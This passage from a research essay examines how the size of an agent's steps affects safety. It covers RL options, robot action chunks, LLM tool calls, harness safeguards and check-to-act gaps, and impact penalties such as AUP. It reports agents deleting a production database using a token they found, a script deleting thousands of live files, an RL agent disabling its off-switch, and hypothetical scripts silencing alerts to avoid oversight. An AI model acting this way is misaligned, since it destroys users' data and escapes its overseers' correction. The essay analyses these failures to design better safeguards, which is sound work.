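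The usual remedy is a deliberation cost, a small penalty η for ending an option. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) justifies the penalty by the computing time that a new decision takes. It shows that if an option continues with probability κ at each step, the penalty averages (1 − γκ)η per step, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.9 this is about 0.11η, compared with η for options that last a single step, so longer options are penalized less per step. The training update replaces A, the value of continuing minus the value of choosing again, with A + η. If continuing is worth 9.8 and choosing again is worth 10, an agent with η = 0.5 learns to continue. In effect, the designer gives up any interruption that would gain less than η.

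Harb and colleagues tested this on four Atari games. Without the cost, options soon ended at every step. With it, the agent in Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, switched options mostly at intersections. At η = 0.02, its score rose from 512 to 880, and the score in another game, Hero, rose from 2,625 to 20,100. Both scores were lower at η = 0.03 than at 0.02. Harb and colleagues note that the effect depends on how large η is relative to the game's rewards. These results don't establish how large η can safely be. A hazard that lowers the estimated value of continuing by less than η won't make the agent reconsider, even though reconsidering might take little computation.

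A poorly chosen cost can make an agent slow to adapt. In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026) compared several costs, including one proposed by Leal, Melchiades and Ramos in 2025 that penalizes short options most and shrinks as options get longer. Ammoura and colleagues' own method sets the cost to how much better the current option is than the best alternative, or to zero if the alternative is better. They trained agents in a four-room grid, then tested them and averaged the results over ten training runs.

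| Cost of ending an option | Average option length, in steps | Steps to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 26.6 |
| Fixed, at 0.01 | 2.3 | 30.2 |
| Depends on duration | 27.3 | 68.7 |
| Depends on the best alternative | 3.0 | 19.1 |

The agents with the longest options took the longest routes. In a second task, agents learned to guide a ball through a maze, and after 250 episodes Ammoura and colleagues moved the goal. Over the next ten episodes, agents with the new cost reached the goal 52% of the time, compared with 18% for a fixed cost and 15% for the duration-based one. Results varied widely between runs, and all of these agents eventually recovered. But they took many episodes to stop relying on options that no longer worked, whereas a robot has to notice a person within a second or so.

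It isn't even clear that learned ending rules are useful. In the same kind of grid, Liu and Jing compared them with forcing every option to end after one step, so that the agent chose again each time. When every step had a fixed penalty, agents with one option needed about 963 steps to reach the goal either way. With eight options, they needed 117 steps with learned ending rules and 123 without, so the benefit of having more options didn't come from committing to them.

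Liu and Jing trace the benefit to a flaw in the learning method. In roughly 60% of states, a typical option locked onto a bad action early in training and never tried another. Extra options helped because they were less likely to have all failed in the same state. In the version that rewarded only reaching the goal, making the inner policies explore more cut the steps a single option needed from 307 to 55. This is encouraging for safety because it suggests that an agent can sometimes keep the benefits of options while reconsidering at every step. But the evidence comes mainly from a grid of 104 cells, where reconsidering has almost no drawback, and their tests with neural networks showed no consistent pattern for the rules that end options.

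### Penalizing surprise and estimating danger

The methods so far learn options for reward alone. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, add a penalty for unpredictability. After each step, a learning agent can compare what it expected with the reward it received and its new estimate of the future. The difference is the temporal-difference error, δ. Their agent maximizes

Q(s, o) − ψ · E[δ²]

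where ψ sets how much it dislikes surprises. In practice, the method applies the penalty only to the state and option with which an episode begins.

Jain and colleagues put a patch of "frozen" cells in a four-room grid. Entering a frozen cell gave a random reward between −15 and 15, averaging zero, while ordinary cells always gave zero. An agent that maximizes only average reward has no reason to avoid the frozen cells, and the ordinary option-critic agent took the shortest route across them. With a penalty of ψ = 0.05, the agent mostly went around, and its total reward varied less between episodes. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the average score rose from 2,285 to 2,711 at ψ = 0.10. In Q\*bert, however, a stronger penalty of ψ = 0.25 lowered the score to 298, from 16,881 with no penalty.

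This is safety in a narrow sense, because the penalty measures surprise, not harm. Damage that the designers left out of the reward produces no surprise, however severe. The penalty also leaves the rule for when an option ends unchanged, because Jain and colleagues assume that each option's inner policy already handles safety. Their agent may learn to avoid icy routes, but it does not become more likely to abandon a route when it meets unexpected ice.

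A more direct approach is to estimate how likely an option is to break an explicit safety rule before it ends. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, start from a program that gives the probability p that a single move is safe. They then define the safety of a whole option as the expected product over its steps:

P(safe | s, o) = E[p₀ · p₁ · … · p_(k−1)]

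Small risks add up quickly under this definition. If every step is 99% safe, an option of ten steps is about 90% safe and one of 50 steps about 61%. The agent learns to estimate each option's safety from experience, without a model of its surroundings, and multiplies its preference for the option by that estimate. If it is equally inclined toward two options that are 90% and 30% safe, it picks the less safe one a quarter of the time instead of half.

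Ascari and colleagues tested this in a simulated town where pedestrians block the shortest route whenever the school is busy. On one map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of being forced to repeat its previous move, so a shield that checked only the next cell reacted too late. The option-level method led to 75% fewer safety violations during training than that shield did, or 98% fewer if the agent had learned the safety estimates beforehand.

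So longer steps don't have to be less safe, provided the agent judges the whole step before starting it. But the conditions were favorable. Ascari and colleagues wrote the options by hand and gave the agent correct safety rules and perfect sensors. The school also stayed either busy or quiet for a whole episode, so the agent could know about the pedestrians before choosing. The person who steps in front of the crossing robot is a harder case, because the robot's initial estimate may already be wrong.

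### Action chunks in robots

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These networks are often too slow to compute every motor command separately, so they predict an action chunk, a series of future actions that the robot carries out in order. A chunk is like a macro-action that the model generates anew each time. The robot's reaction time depends on how much of a chunk it executes before switching to the next one.

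Three quantities, all measured in control steps, describe the timing. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) calls the number of actions in a chunk the prediction horizon, H, and the number the robot carries out before moving to the next chunk the execution horizon, here written e. The inference delay, d, is the time between an observation and the chunk based on it. *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025) shows that a robot that keeps moving while it computes needs

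d ≤ e ≤ H − d

If e is shorter than d, the robot runs out of actions while it waits for the next chunk. If e is longer than H − d, the old chunk ends before the new one is ready. Every action is based on an observation that is between d and d + e steps old.

Suppose a robot has a control step of 20 milliseconds, a delay of 5 steps and chunks of 50 actions. The last column shows how far it would travel at one meter per second before responding to a person who appeared just after an observation.

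| Actions executed per chunk (e) | Oldest observation in use | Distance traveled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 seconds | 20 centimeters |
| 25 | 0.6 seconds | 60 centimeters |
| 45 | 1 second | 1 meter |

Executing fewer actions per chunk shortens the robot's reaction time, but only down to the limit set by the delay. Shortening it further requires a faster model or a faster connection. *FutureRTC* (2026) predicts that delays will grow as models get larger and run on remote computers.

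Short execution horizons also make movement jerky, because two chunks computed a moment apart may conflict, for instance over which side of an obstacle to pass. Longer chunks help keep the movement consistent. The robot could stop after each chunk and compute the next one from a new observation, but it would then stand still for d steps every time. To avoid these pauses, it would have to compute each chunk within a single control step, which *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes as practically unattainable. Pausing may be safer for a slow robot near people, but it would be a poor choice for one that has to keep something balanced.

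Real-Time Chunking, a method from *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. The robot will execute d more actions from the old chunk before the new one is ready, so the method treats those actions as fixed and generates the rest to fit them, much as image software fills in a missing part of a picture. It also uses the remaining overlap between the two chunks as a softer guide. With H = 50 and e = 25, the overlap is 25 actions, or half a second of movement. The later version in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* uses only the first d actions, which would be 5 here. A longer overlap should make the movement smoother, but it may hold the new chunk closer to a plan the model made before the person appeared.

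In Real-Time Chunking, the designer also only partly controls the execution horizon. The user sets a minimum number of actions, and the robot executes that many or as many as the delay requires, whichever is larger. With a minimum of 10 and a delay of 5, the robot acts on observations up to 15 steps, or 0.3 seconds, old. If a slow network raises the delay to 20 steps, the execution horizon also rises to 20, and the robot acts on observations up to 0.8 seconds old.

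## How much one tool call does in a language-model agent

A language model often determines how much each tool call does, because it writes the call itself, whereas engineers set the number of movements in a robot's action chunk. The agent with the full disk can request a single deletion or submit a program that performs a thousand, and both go through the same loop.

### The agent loop

Each round starts with a text that contains the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier calls. The model continues this text and may write a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and some arguments, such as the folder to list. The model then stops. An ordinary program, which developers call a harness, reads the call, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and starts the model again. Anthropic's developer guide *Computer use tool* uses the term "agent loop" for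 this cycle repeating without input from the user.

The model makes decisions as it generates text and gets new information when a tool call returns a result. It can't access the disk directly, so the harness can refuse any call. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) sort existing safeguards by when they act: before the model plans anything, just before a call runs, while the software is running, before an effect leaves the system, or afterwards. Later safeguards can use more evidence but may act too late to prevent damage. Many coding agents, including Codex CLI and Claude Code, check each call just before it runs, using lists of permitted commands or asking the user for approval.

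A safeguard can also act before the model has finished choosing an action. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, trained a small module that revises an agent's reasoning just before the agent commits to one. Averaged over ten combinations of model and harness, the module raised the completion rate by 18.2 percentage points on authorized tasks that looked risky, and the safety rate by 5.4 points on unauthorized tasks that looked routine.

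### From a click to a delegated task

The table lists kinds of call in rough order of how much the model commits to before it receives another result.

| Kind of call | What the model fixes in advance | What limits the number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Click | A position or a button | One input at a time |
| Single-purpose function | The function and its arguments | Whatever the function's author allowed |
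| Batch of calls | Every call and its arguments | The length of the list |
| Shell command | A command, often with a pattern | How many files match the pattern |
| Script that calls tools | Rules for choosing later calls | The script's loops and time limit |
| Task for another agent | A goal | The other agent's decisions |

This is not a ranking of danger. A single click on "Confirm" can do more harm than a long script that only reads files.

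In a batch, the model must write every action before it knows how the first one went. Anthropic gives the example of clicking a search box, typing a query and taking a screenshot. The harness runs the actions in order and stops if one fails, but if a click lands in the wrong text box without causing an error, the query is typed there. Because one batch can complete a multistep operation, Anthropic advises developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to ask before each action. Developers can also limit the model to one action per turn.

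Some batches include conditions. The instructions for *Hybrid Computer Use*, an interface from October 2026, tell the agent to put all the actions it can decide on from one screenshot into one call. Such a call can click a button, wait for a certain menu item to appear, and only then click again.

A script can also calculate later arguments from earlier results. This makes it more like an option than a macro-action, but it can respond only in ways the model wrote into it. When a model hands a task to another agent, that agent can observe and reconsider at every step, but the first model gets no information about what happened until the other agent reports back.

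Programmatic tool calling, which Anthropic and OpenAI both offer, allows outside checks while a script is running. In Anthropic's version, the script runs in an isolated container and pauses whenever it calls a tool. The developer's application runs the tool and returns the result, and the script continues. Only the script's final output reaches the model, but the application can check every call.

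### Clearing the disk in three ways

Suppose all 1,000 log files are more than 30 days old. The agent could inspect and delete them one at a time, write a script that lists the folder and calls a deletion tool for each old file, or delete them all with a single shell command.

| Method | Decisions | Results the model receives | Items the harness can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function at a time | 2,001 | 2,001 | 2,001 calls |
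| Script that calls tools | 1 | 1 | The script and 1,001 calls |
| Shell command | 1 | 1 | One command |

The script and the shell command give the model equally few chances to notice a mistake, but with the script, the harness can check each deletion. It could, for example, refuse to delete any file with "accounts" in its name. OpenAI advises developers to check the arguments and permissions of every call, even when a program makes it.

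Human reviewers have to respond quickly, however. In Anthropic's version, the script stops waiting for a result after about four minutes, and the model typically retries the call. If a reviewer approves the first request late and the harness runs both calls, the operation could happen twice. OpenAI recommends designing tools so that repeating a call does no harm, which is easy for deleting a file but harder for sending a payment.

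A shell command can leave a safeguard with too little information. Chen and colleagues put this formally. Let H and H′ be two possible histories of a task, and let π_M(H) be the part of H that safeguard M can observe. If

π_M(H) = π_M(H′)

then M cannot distinguish the two, even if H is harmless and H′ is not. A command to delete everything older than 30 days reads the same whether or not the folder contains the only copy of last year's accounts. A safeguard that receives only the command has to allow both clean-ups or block both. To do better, it would need to look inside the folder.

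Smaller calls don't always solve this problem. In another example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message to the team's chat channel. Each call is reasonable, and the leak is apparent only when someone considers the calls together. Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky multi-tool workflows. Safeguards they adapted from existing approaches caught 14 of the violations before they took effect. Their own system, which holds back outside effects until it has checked the whole task, caught all 45.

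For the disk, batches may be a good compromise. The agent could read the first lines of 50 files in one turn and delete the unneeded ones in the next. It would make 1 + 20 + 20 = 41 decisions and still see part of every file before deciding whether to delete it. Reading a log changes nothing, so there is little reason to read the logs one by one.

### Why developers choose larger calls

Agents often do better with larger calls. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically required several tools. In one condition, the models wrote Python code, which could contain loops and pass results from one tool to another. In the other two, they requested tools in plain text or in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Code gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The best model, a version of GPT-4,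 completed 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It took an average of 5.5 turns with code and 7.7 with text.

Step size was probably not the only cause. Models train on a lot of code, and in a separate test that required only one call, most of them did as well or better with code even though loops couldn't help. Wang and colleagues also stopped every attempt after ten turns, which favors agents that do more per turn. They measured whether agents finished their tasks, not what else the agents changed along the way.

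Current models show smaller but still useful gains. In Anthropic's tests on web research, programmatic tool calling improved performance by an average of 11% and used 24% fewer input tokens. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, it cut billed input tokens by about 38% without affecting accuracy. A script saves little if the model has to think about each result. On customer-service tasks where each turn needed only one or two calls in sequence, scores stayed the same and the cost rose by about 8%.

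These savings come largely from keeping intermediate results out of the model's input. Anthropic gives the example of checking whether 20 employees have exceeded their travel budgets. With direct calls, the model reads thousands of expense items in 20 rounds, whereas with a script it reads a few lines naming the employees who overspent. Anything suspicious in another employee's records never reaches the model unless the script looks for it.

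Batches mainly save time. In Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use*, a customer that automates insurance claims says its longest workflow fell from 32 minutes to 13, and its cost per task fell by about 30%, after switching to the version with several actions per turn. This is one customer's testimonial in a product announcement, but a large saving is plausible when the model doesn't have to run after every click.

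The companies' advice reflects some of the risks. OpenAI recommends direct calls by default for actions that change data or need approval, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary". It recommends programs for filtering or combining results. But it also recommends code over individual mouse and keyboard actions when GPT-6 Astra operates a browser or desktop. Its sample instructions include checking the screen after a short group of actions, and it advises developers to have users confirm purchases and destructive changes. Anthropic does not let scripts use its mouse and keyboard tools through programmatic tool calling.

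### The gap between checking and acting

An agent may check something correctly and still act wrongly because what it checked has since changed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the classic case, a program verifies that it may open a file, and an attacker replaces the file before the program opens it.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the problem for agents that use web browsers. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent checks it, and s_u its state when the agent acts. Bind(a, s) is the button or value that action a refers to in state s. The agent is vulnerable when

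s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

For example, an agent decides to click a link, but an advertisement loads on top of it and receives the click. Or an agent decides to buy a ticket because the $500 price is below the user's $600 limit, but the price rises to $700 before the agent presses the button.

All ten agents that Jiang and colleagues tested failed on at least one kind of change. Agents that clicked on screen coordinates were easy to misdirect by moving things around. Agents that selected a button by its identity often avoided this, because the action failed if the button disappeared. But selecting by identity didn't help when the button stayed in place and the price changed.

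If the agent does all its checking before a step, a longer step leaves more time between the check and the last action. Suppose that about once a minute, another program starts using one of the 1,000 old log files again, and the agent should leave such files alone. If the agent takes five seconds to decide and the deletions take ten seconds, the last file is deleted 15 seconds after the check. A script can shorten this delay by checking each file immediately before deleting it.

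| Method | Time from check to deletion | Expected wrong deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Model checks each file, then deletes it | 5 seconds | 0.08 |
| Model checks all files, then runs a script | 5 to 15 seconds | 0.17 |
| Script checks each file just before deleting it | At most 0.01 seconds | Less than 0.0002 |

The largest step can therefore have either the widest or the narrowest gap, depending on who or what does the checking. A script can quickly test whether a file is in use, but it can't easily test whether somebody would miss the file.

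Lilienthal and Hong (2025) measured a similar effect in *Mind the Gap*. They examined 66 tasks in simulated banking, travel and office environments and judged that 56 contained a check that could become outdated before the agent relied on it. When they combined pairs of tools so that one call both checked and acted, the average gap between check and action fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Finding the right pairs was the hard part, and their automatic method, which relied on tool descriptions, detected only 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's standard solutions. They measured how long the agents were exposed and did not count attacks or losses.

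Another approach is to check again just before acting. Jiang and colleagues built a monitor that records changes to a page while the agent is thinking and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. This reduces the gap to roughly a tenth of a second, though an agent might rarely get to act on a page that changes constantly. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) places checks during the model's reasoning, before the action and after it. Human approval needs a similar safeguard because people take time to answer. OpenAI's sample code checks whether a click falls on the permitted button, then checks again after approval in case the page has changed.

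Model speed is only part of the problem. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) distinguish four moments: when the environment changes, when the agent can observe the change, when the agent can no longer alter its action, and when the application receives the action. They compared two versions of the same tasks, giving the agent the same changing screenshots on the same schedule in both. The agent succeeded 96% of the time when the correct response remained valid until it acted, and 29% of the time when the response could become invalid before then.

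In one task, an agent had to click a moving balloon. At higher speeds, it always missed when it aimed at the balloon's original position and always hit when the software updated the position just before the click, even though the model took equally long in both cases. Updating the position works here because the balloon is still the right thing to click after it moves. But if the price beside a "Buy" button has gone up, updating the button's position would only make a mistaken purchase more likely. Chen and Wang's controller therefore starts a new decision when the action itself is no longer appropriate.

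These problems may be so common because few researchers have studied them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveys the field and lists only two studies of the gap between checking and acting, one of them by Lilienthal and Hong.

### What caused two large deletions

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026 used one command, so it could hardly have taken a smaller step. It could have taken an extra step, such as checking what the storage volume contained, but nothing required it to. The agent chose to send the command because it misjudged the situation. But if the access token it found had not allowed it to delete storage, the database would have survived whatever the agent believed.

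Reviewing each call before it ran might not have prevented the deletion. The command carried a valid token, and the warning sign was that the agent had found this token in an earlier step rather than being given it for the task. A reviewer who saw only the final command would have had to ask where the token came from.

Step size mattered much more when Claude Code reportedly deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The agent again started with a misjudgment, misreading the pointers to other folders, but its script then repeated the error about 470 times a second. An agent deleting files individually, at five seconds per decision, would have removed about 20 in that time, and its user would have had time to notice that files were missing from the live project.

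Permissions also contributed. If the script had been able to write only to the testing environment, it could not have deleted the live files. Asking the agent to list the files first might have helped less than expected, because files reached through such a pointer can appear under the testing folder's own path. Their names might have looked harmless, and the number of files would have been a better clue.

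### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to give the same model small and large tools and compare how much harm it does with each. Wang and colleagues varied the size of the calls but measured only success and the number of turns. Lilienthal and Hong compared separate and combined tools but measured only the time between them.

Yang and colleagues measured how the harness affects safety by running GPT-5.5 in two harnesses with the same prompts and tools. In OpenClaw, which pushes the agent to keep using tools until it has finished, the agent completed 36.6% of authorized tasks that looked risky, compared with 28.1% in Codex. Its safety rate on unauthorized tasks that looked routine was 99.5% in OpenClaw and 98.9% in Codex. A harness can therefore make an agent more willing to act without making it noticeably less safe, but this doesn't show what larger tool calls would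 do, because the tools stayed the same.

A direct test could repeat Wang and colleagues' comparison in an environment with files that the agent must not delete. It should count harm per completed task, because an agent that takes fewer steps could cause more harm per step but less per task. It should also keep permissions the same, because differences in what each tool can access might otherwise explain the result. OpenAI advises developers to compare programs against direct tool calls on their own tasks, and lists unwanted side effects among the things to measure.

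## Impact penalties when an action is split or merged

Because designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone, they can subtract an impact penalty from its reward whenever an action changes the world, or the agent's own abilities, compared with doing nothing. The calculation compares situations at the ends of steps, so the penalty can depend on where the steps end. Deleting a thousand log files with one script may incur exactly the same penalty as deleting them one by one. But merging steps can hide a dangerous change, and splitting them can produce a large penalty for a harmless plan.

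### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by how much harder it becomes to reach other states. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γ_r^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, the maximum is over all policies, and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ_r = 1, this is simply the agent's best chance of ever getting there. Relative reachability compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, which represents how things would otherwise have been:

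d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum runs over every state y, and |S| is the number of states. The penalty counts only losses of reachability. An agent that breaks a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than an agent that breaks one, so it gets a larger penalty. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, reaches its maximum when the first vase breaks. Krakovna and colleagues tried the simpler penalty in a grid world, and their agent pushed a box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck. With relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer route and pushed the box aside.

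Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses goals instead of states. In the version from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, designers supply several auxiliary reward functions, and the agent learns how well it could do at each one. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most it could earn under the i-th function after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

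Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. Scale(s) is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), which makes the penalty a fraction of what the agent could achieve after doing nothing.

The auxiliary goals don't have to be goals people care about. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects that nobody had described to the agent. They argue that seemingly unrelated goals often depend on the same things, as when damage to a factory machine interferes with every product it could make. AUP counts gains as well as losses because an agent that escapes being switched off becomes better able to achieve almost anything.

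Step length affects both measures through the discount factor. With γ_r = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90. If designers split every step into ten, the same state is 100 steps away and its reachability falls to 0.37, even though the agent would get there just as quickly. Raising the discount factor to about 0.999 corrects this. If designers don't make the same correction for AUP, the agent effectively looks less far ahead, and Turner and colleagues found that low discount factors lead to large penalties for ordinary movement.

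### Three baselines

Researchers have tried comparing the agent's situation with three different baselines. The last column gives a problem that Krakovna and colleagues describe for each.

| Baseline | Compared with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent takes a customer's sushi off a conveyor belt, because eating it would be irreversible |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back to break |
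| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The penalty can miss harm that happens later |

With the first two baselines, the agent receives a penalty at every step for as long as the difference lasts. Suppose the penalty for a broken vase is 0.1 per step and the agent keeps working for ten seconds. The total penalty is 1 if the agent takes one step per second, but 10 if it takes ten steps per second. A single reward for finishing the task doesn't grow with the number of steps, so designers who shorten the steps also have to reduce the penalty per step. With stepwise inaction, the agent receives a penalty for the vase only once, when it breaks it.

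### Why splitting a plan doesn't make it cheaper

Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, first proposed AUP in the 2018 forum post *Towards a New Impact Measure*. That version applies to whole plans. Turner anticipated the worry that the penalty might be too lenient at most step sizes, and replied that splitting a plan into finer steps never lowers the total penalty.

Consider one auxiliary goal and a plan of n actions. Let W_k be the utility the agent expects to be able to attain if it carries out the first k actions and then does nothing until the plan would have ended. The penalty for action k is

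|W_k − W_(k−1)|

In Turner's example, the plan is to open a door, walk across the room and sit down. The penalty for opening the door compares "open, wait, wait" with "wait, wait, wait". The penalty for walking compares "open, walk, wait" with "open, wait, wait". The second comparison therefore starts where the first one ended, and the differences add up neatly:

W_n − W_0 = (W_1 − W_0) + (W_2 − W_1) + … + (W_n − W_(n−1))

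By the triangle inequality, the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes:

|W_n − W_0| ≤ |W_1 − W_0| + |W_2 − W_1| + … + |W_n − W_(n−1)|

The left side is the penalty if the whole plan counts as one action, and the right side is the total penalty if the actions count separately. The inequality also holds for any stretch of the plan, and for many goals at once because AUP adds up their penalties. If outcomes are random, the inequality holds on average, but in a lucky run the separate penalties can total less than the single penalty.

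Splitting an action doesn't change the total penalty when every step changes a goal's attainable utility in the same direction. If deleting each of the thousand log files lowers the attainable utility of some goal by 0.0001, the penalty for that goal is 0.1 whether the agent uses one script or a thousand separate deletions. The freed space may help with other goals, but those gains don't offset the loss because AUP takes the absolute value of the change for each goal separately.

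Merging makes a difference when the attainable utility of a single goal falls and then recovers. Suppose that a robot resets a freezer full of vaccines by unplugging it and plugging it back in. For the goal of vaccinating people, attainable utility starts at 1.0. If the robot unplugged the freezer and then did nothing, the vaccines would spoil and attainable utility would be 0.2. If it plugs the freezer back in, the value is 1.0 again. As two actions, this costs

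|0.2 − 1.0| + |1.0 − 0.2| = 1.6

As one action, it costs |1.0 − 1.0| = 0. A penalty that counts only losses would give 0.8 and 0.

### Where the argument fails

The proof doesn't carry over to the later reinforcement-learning version, which looks only one step ahead. To see why, judge each step by the attainable utility V of the state it leads to, as Krakovna and colleagues do in their version of AUP. Let N(s) be the state that follows s if the agent does nothing. The penalty at step t is

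|V(s_(t+1)) − V(N(s_t))|

These differences add up as before only if V(N(s_t)) equals V(s_t), meaning that doing nothing leaves attainable utility unchanged. This is true in a world where only the agent changes anything, but not in one that also changes by itself.

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a vase on a moving conveyor belt. Suppose the vase will fall off one step later. After the first step, the vase is intact and the agent could still save it, so V is 1 whether or not the agent put it there, and the penalty is 0. The agent then does nothing and the vase breaks. Doing nothing is also the baseline, so the penalty is again 0. But if the two steps count as one, a broken vase is compared with an intact one, and the penalty is |0 − 1| = 1. Splitting the action therefore lowers the penalty, which is the opposite of what Turner argues about plans.

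This weakness showed up in Turner and colleagues' experiments. In one grid world, the agent is shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. With their discount factor of 0.996, a one-step comparison penalizes disabling the switch by only 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would penalize it by 250. The one-step agent disabled the switch unless λ was above 1. Another version simulated taking the action and then doing nothing until step 9, and compared that with doing nothing the whole time. This agent did not disable the switch.

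Fixing the end of the simulation in this way also makes the refinement argument valid again, because "the first k actions, then nothing until step 9" appears in two successive comparisons, as it does in the plan-based version. But the agents that simulated this way had perfect models of their worlds.

Dividing by Scale(s) causes another problem, even in a static environment. Suppose an agent raises its attainable utility for a single auxiliary goal from 1 to 3. If it does this in one action, the penalty is (3 − 1)/1 = 2. If it goes from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 3, the total penalty is 1/1 + 1/2 = 1.5, because the divisor has grown by the second step. As the steps get smaller, the total approaches the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. For a tenfold gain, the penalty would be 9 in one action and about 2.3 in many small ones. These figures are derived from the formula, and nobody seems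 to have tested the effect on a trained agent, but they suggest that the penalty favors gaining power gradually.

Turner's 2018 version of the penalty divides by the impact of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip. The divisor can't grow because the method always uses the smallest nonzero value calculated so far.

### Three actions at once

Michael Cohen, who was working on a design for safe AI (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), objected in a comment on the post that dangerous changes can cancel out. Suppose that an agent submits three actions at a time and then receives three observations. Formally, this is another agent with more actions to choose from. The five basic actions in Turner and colleagues' grid worlds would become 125 triples. If the first action in a triple dangerously lowers attainable utility and the third dangerously raises it, the total change may be zero.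 Cohen thought that when a problem appears in the mathematics but not in the intuitive argument, this is a reason to distrust the intuition.

Turner replied that impact builds up along the path of the agent's actions. As the steps get finer, the total should approach a well-defined limit, which coarse steps approximate poorly. Turner also expected the everyday notion of an action to be fine enough to avoid the danger.

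Mathematicians call such a limit the total variation, which is the sum of all the rises and falls along a path. It is finite if attainable utility changes smoothly or in a limited number of jumps. If attainable utility fluctuates on every time scale, the sum grows without bound as the steps shrink. Even when the limit exists, the argument doesn't show how small the steps must be for the sum to come close to it.

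Cohen agreed that small steps would solve the problem, but said the argument for AUP's safety had not mentioned them. AUP is unsafe if actions are large enough, so an argument that seems to work for actions of any size must contain a mistake or omit an assumption. Cohen had felt equally sure of the safety argument in an early draft of the other design before finding an error in it. Turner replied that the post had not claimed AUP was safe for highly advanced AI, and agreed that the question needed more work.

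Cohen's point has become more important. In 2018 it may have been reasonable to assume that actions would be small, but a language model can now write a script with a thousand operations and submit it as one tool call.

### Intent verification

An agent might also take extra actions only to reduce its penalty. Turner addressed this with a test called intent verification, which adds 1.01 to the penalty for any action that doesn't make the agent's assigned goal more attainable than doing nothing would. The agent can get at most 1 from the goal, so such an action is never worthwhile.

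Suppose the agent with the full disk expects its user to notice the deletions and reorganize the whole server, which would add to the agent's penalty. The agent could avoid this by turning off the disk alerts. Turning off the alerts as a separate action fails the test because it doesn't free any space. But a script that deletes the files and turns off the alerts does free space, so it passes.

Turner saw this difficulty and gave "go to the store and buy food" as an example of an action too large for the test. For large actions, Turner suggested allowing only those that are best or nearly best for the goal, until the plan has too much impact. A single script that turns off the alerts could still pass this stricter test if doing so made it no worse at freeing space.

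The test can also fail when steps are small. If the alerts might lead the user to stop the clean-up, turning them off helps the agent reach its goal, so it would pass even as a separate action. The difference between acting and waiting also shrinks with the decision interval, so when steps are very short, small errors in the agent's estimates can determine which actions pass.

### Whether step size should matter at all

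Some readers of Turner's post suggested that a penalty should be the same however designers divide up a plan. Turner listed this as an open question. Designers could achieve this by comparing only the end of the plan with doing nothing throughout, which gives |W_n − W_0|, but the agent may then abandon its own plan halfway. Turner wanted agents to be dynamically consistent, meaning that an agent should expect to judge its options later the same way it does now.

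The freezer example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 0.5 as soon as it cuts the power, and λ = 1. At first, the plan to unplug the freezer and plug it back in scores well, because it earns 0.5 with no penalty. But once the freezer is unplugged, the robot plans again from that state. Plugging it in would raise attainable utility from 0.2 to 1.0, which now incurs a penalty of 0.8 and earns no reward, so the robot leaves it unplugged.

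The robot could instead keep comparing everything with the original W_0, so that plugging the freezer back in incurs no penalty. But this is the inaction baseline, which gave an agent a reason to rescue a vase and then let it break.

Adding up the penalties step by step makes the agent consistent, but it can still discourage repairs. If cutting the power earned 1.0, the robot would get 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 in total if it left the freezer unplugged and 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6 if it plugged the freezer back in. It would therefore plan from the start to leave the freezer unplugged, and the vaccines would spoil.

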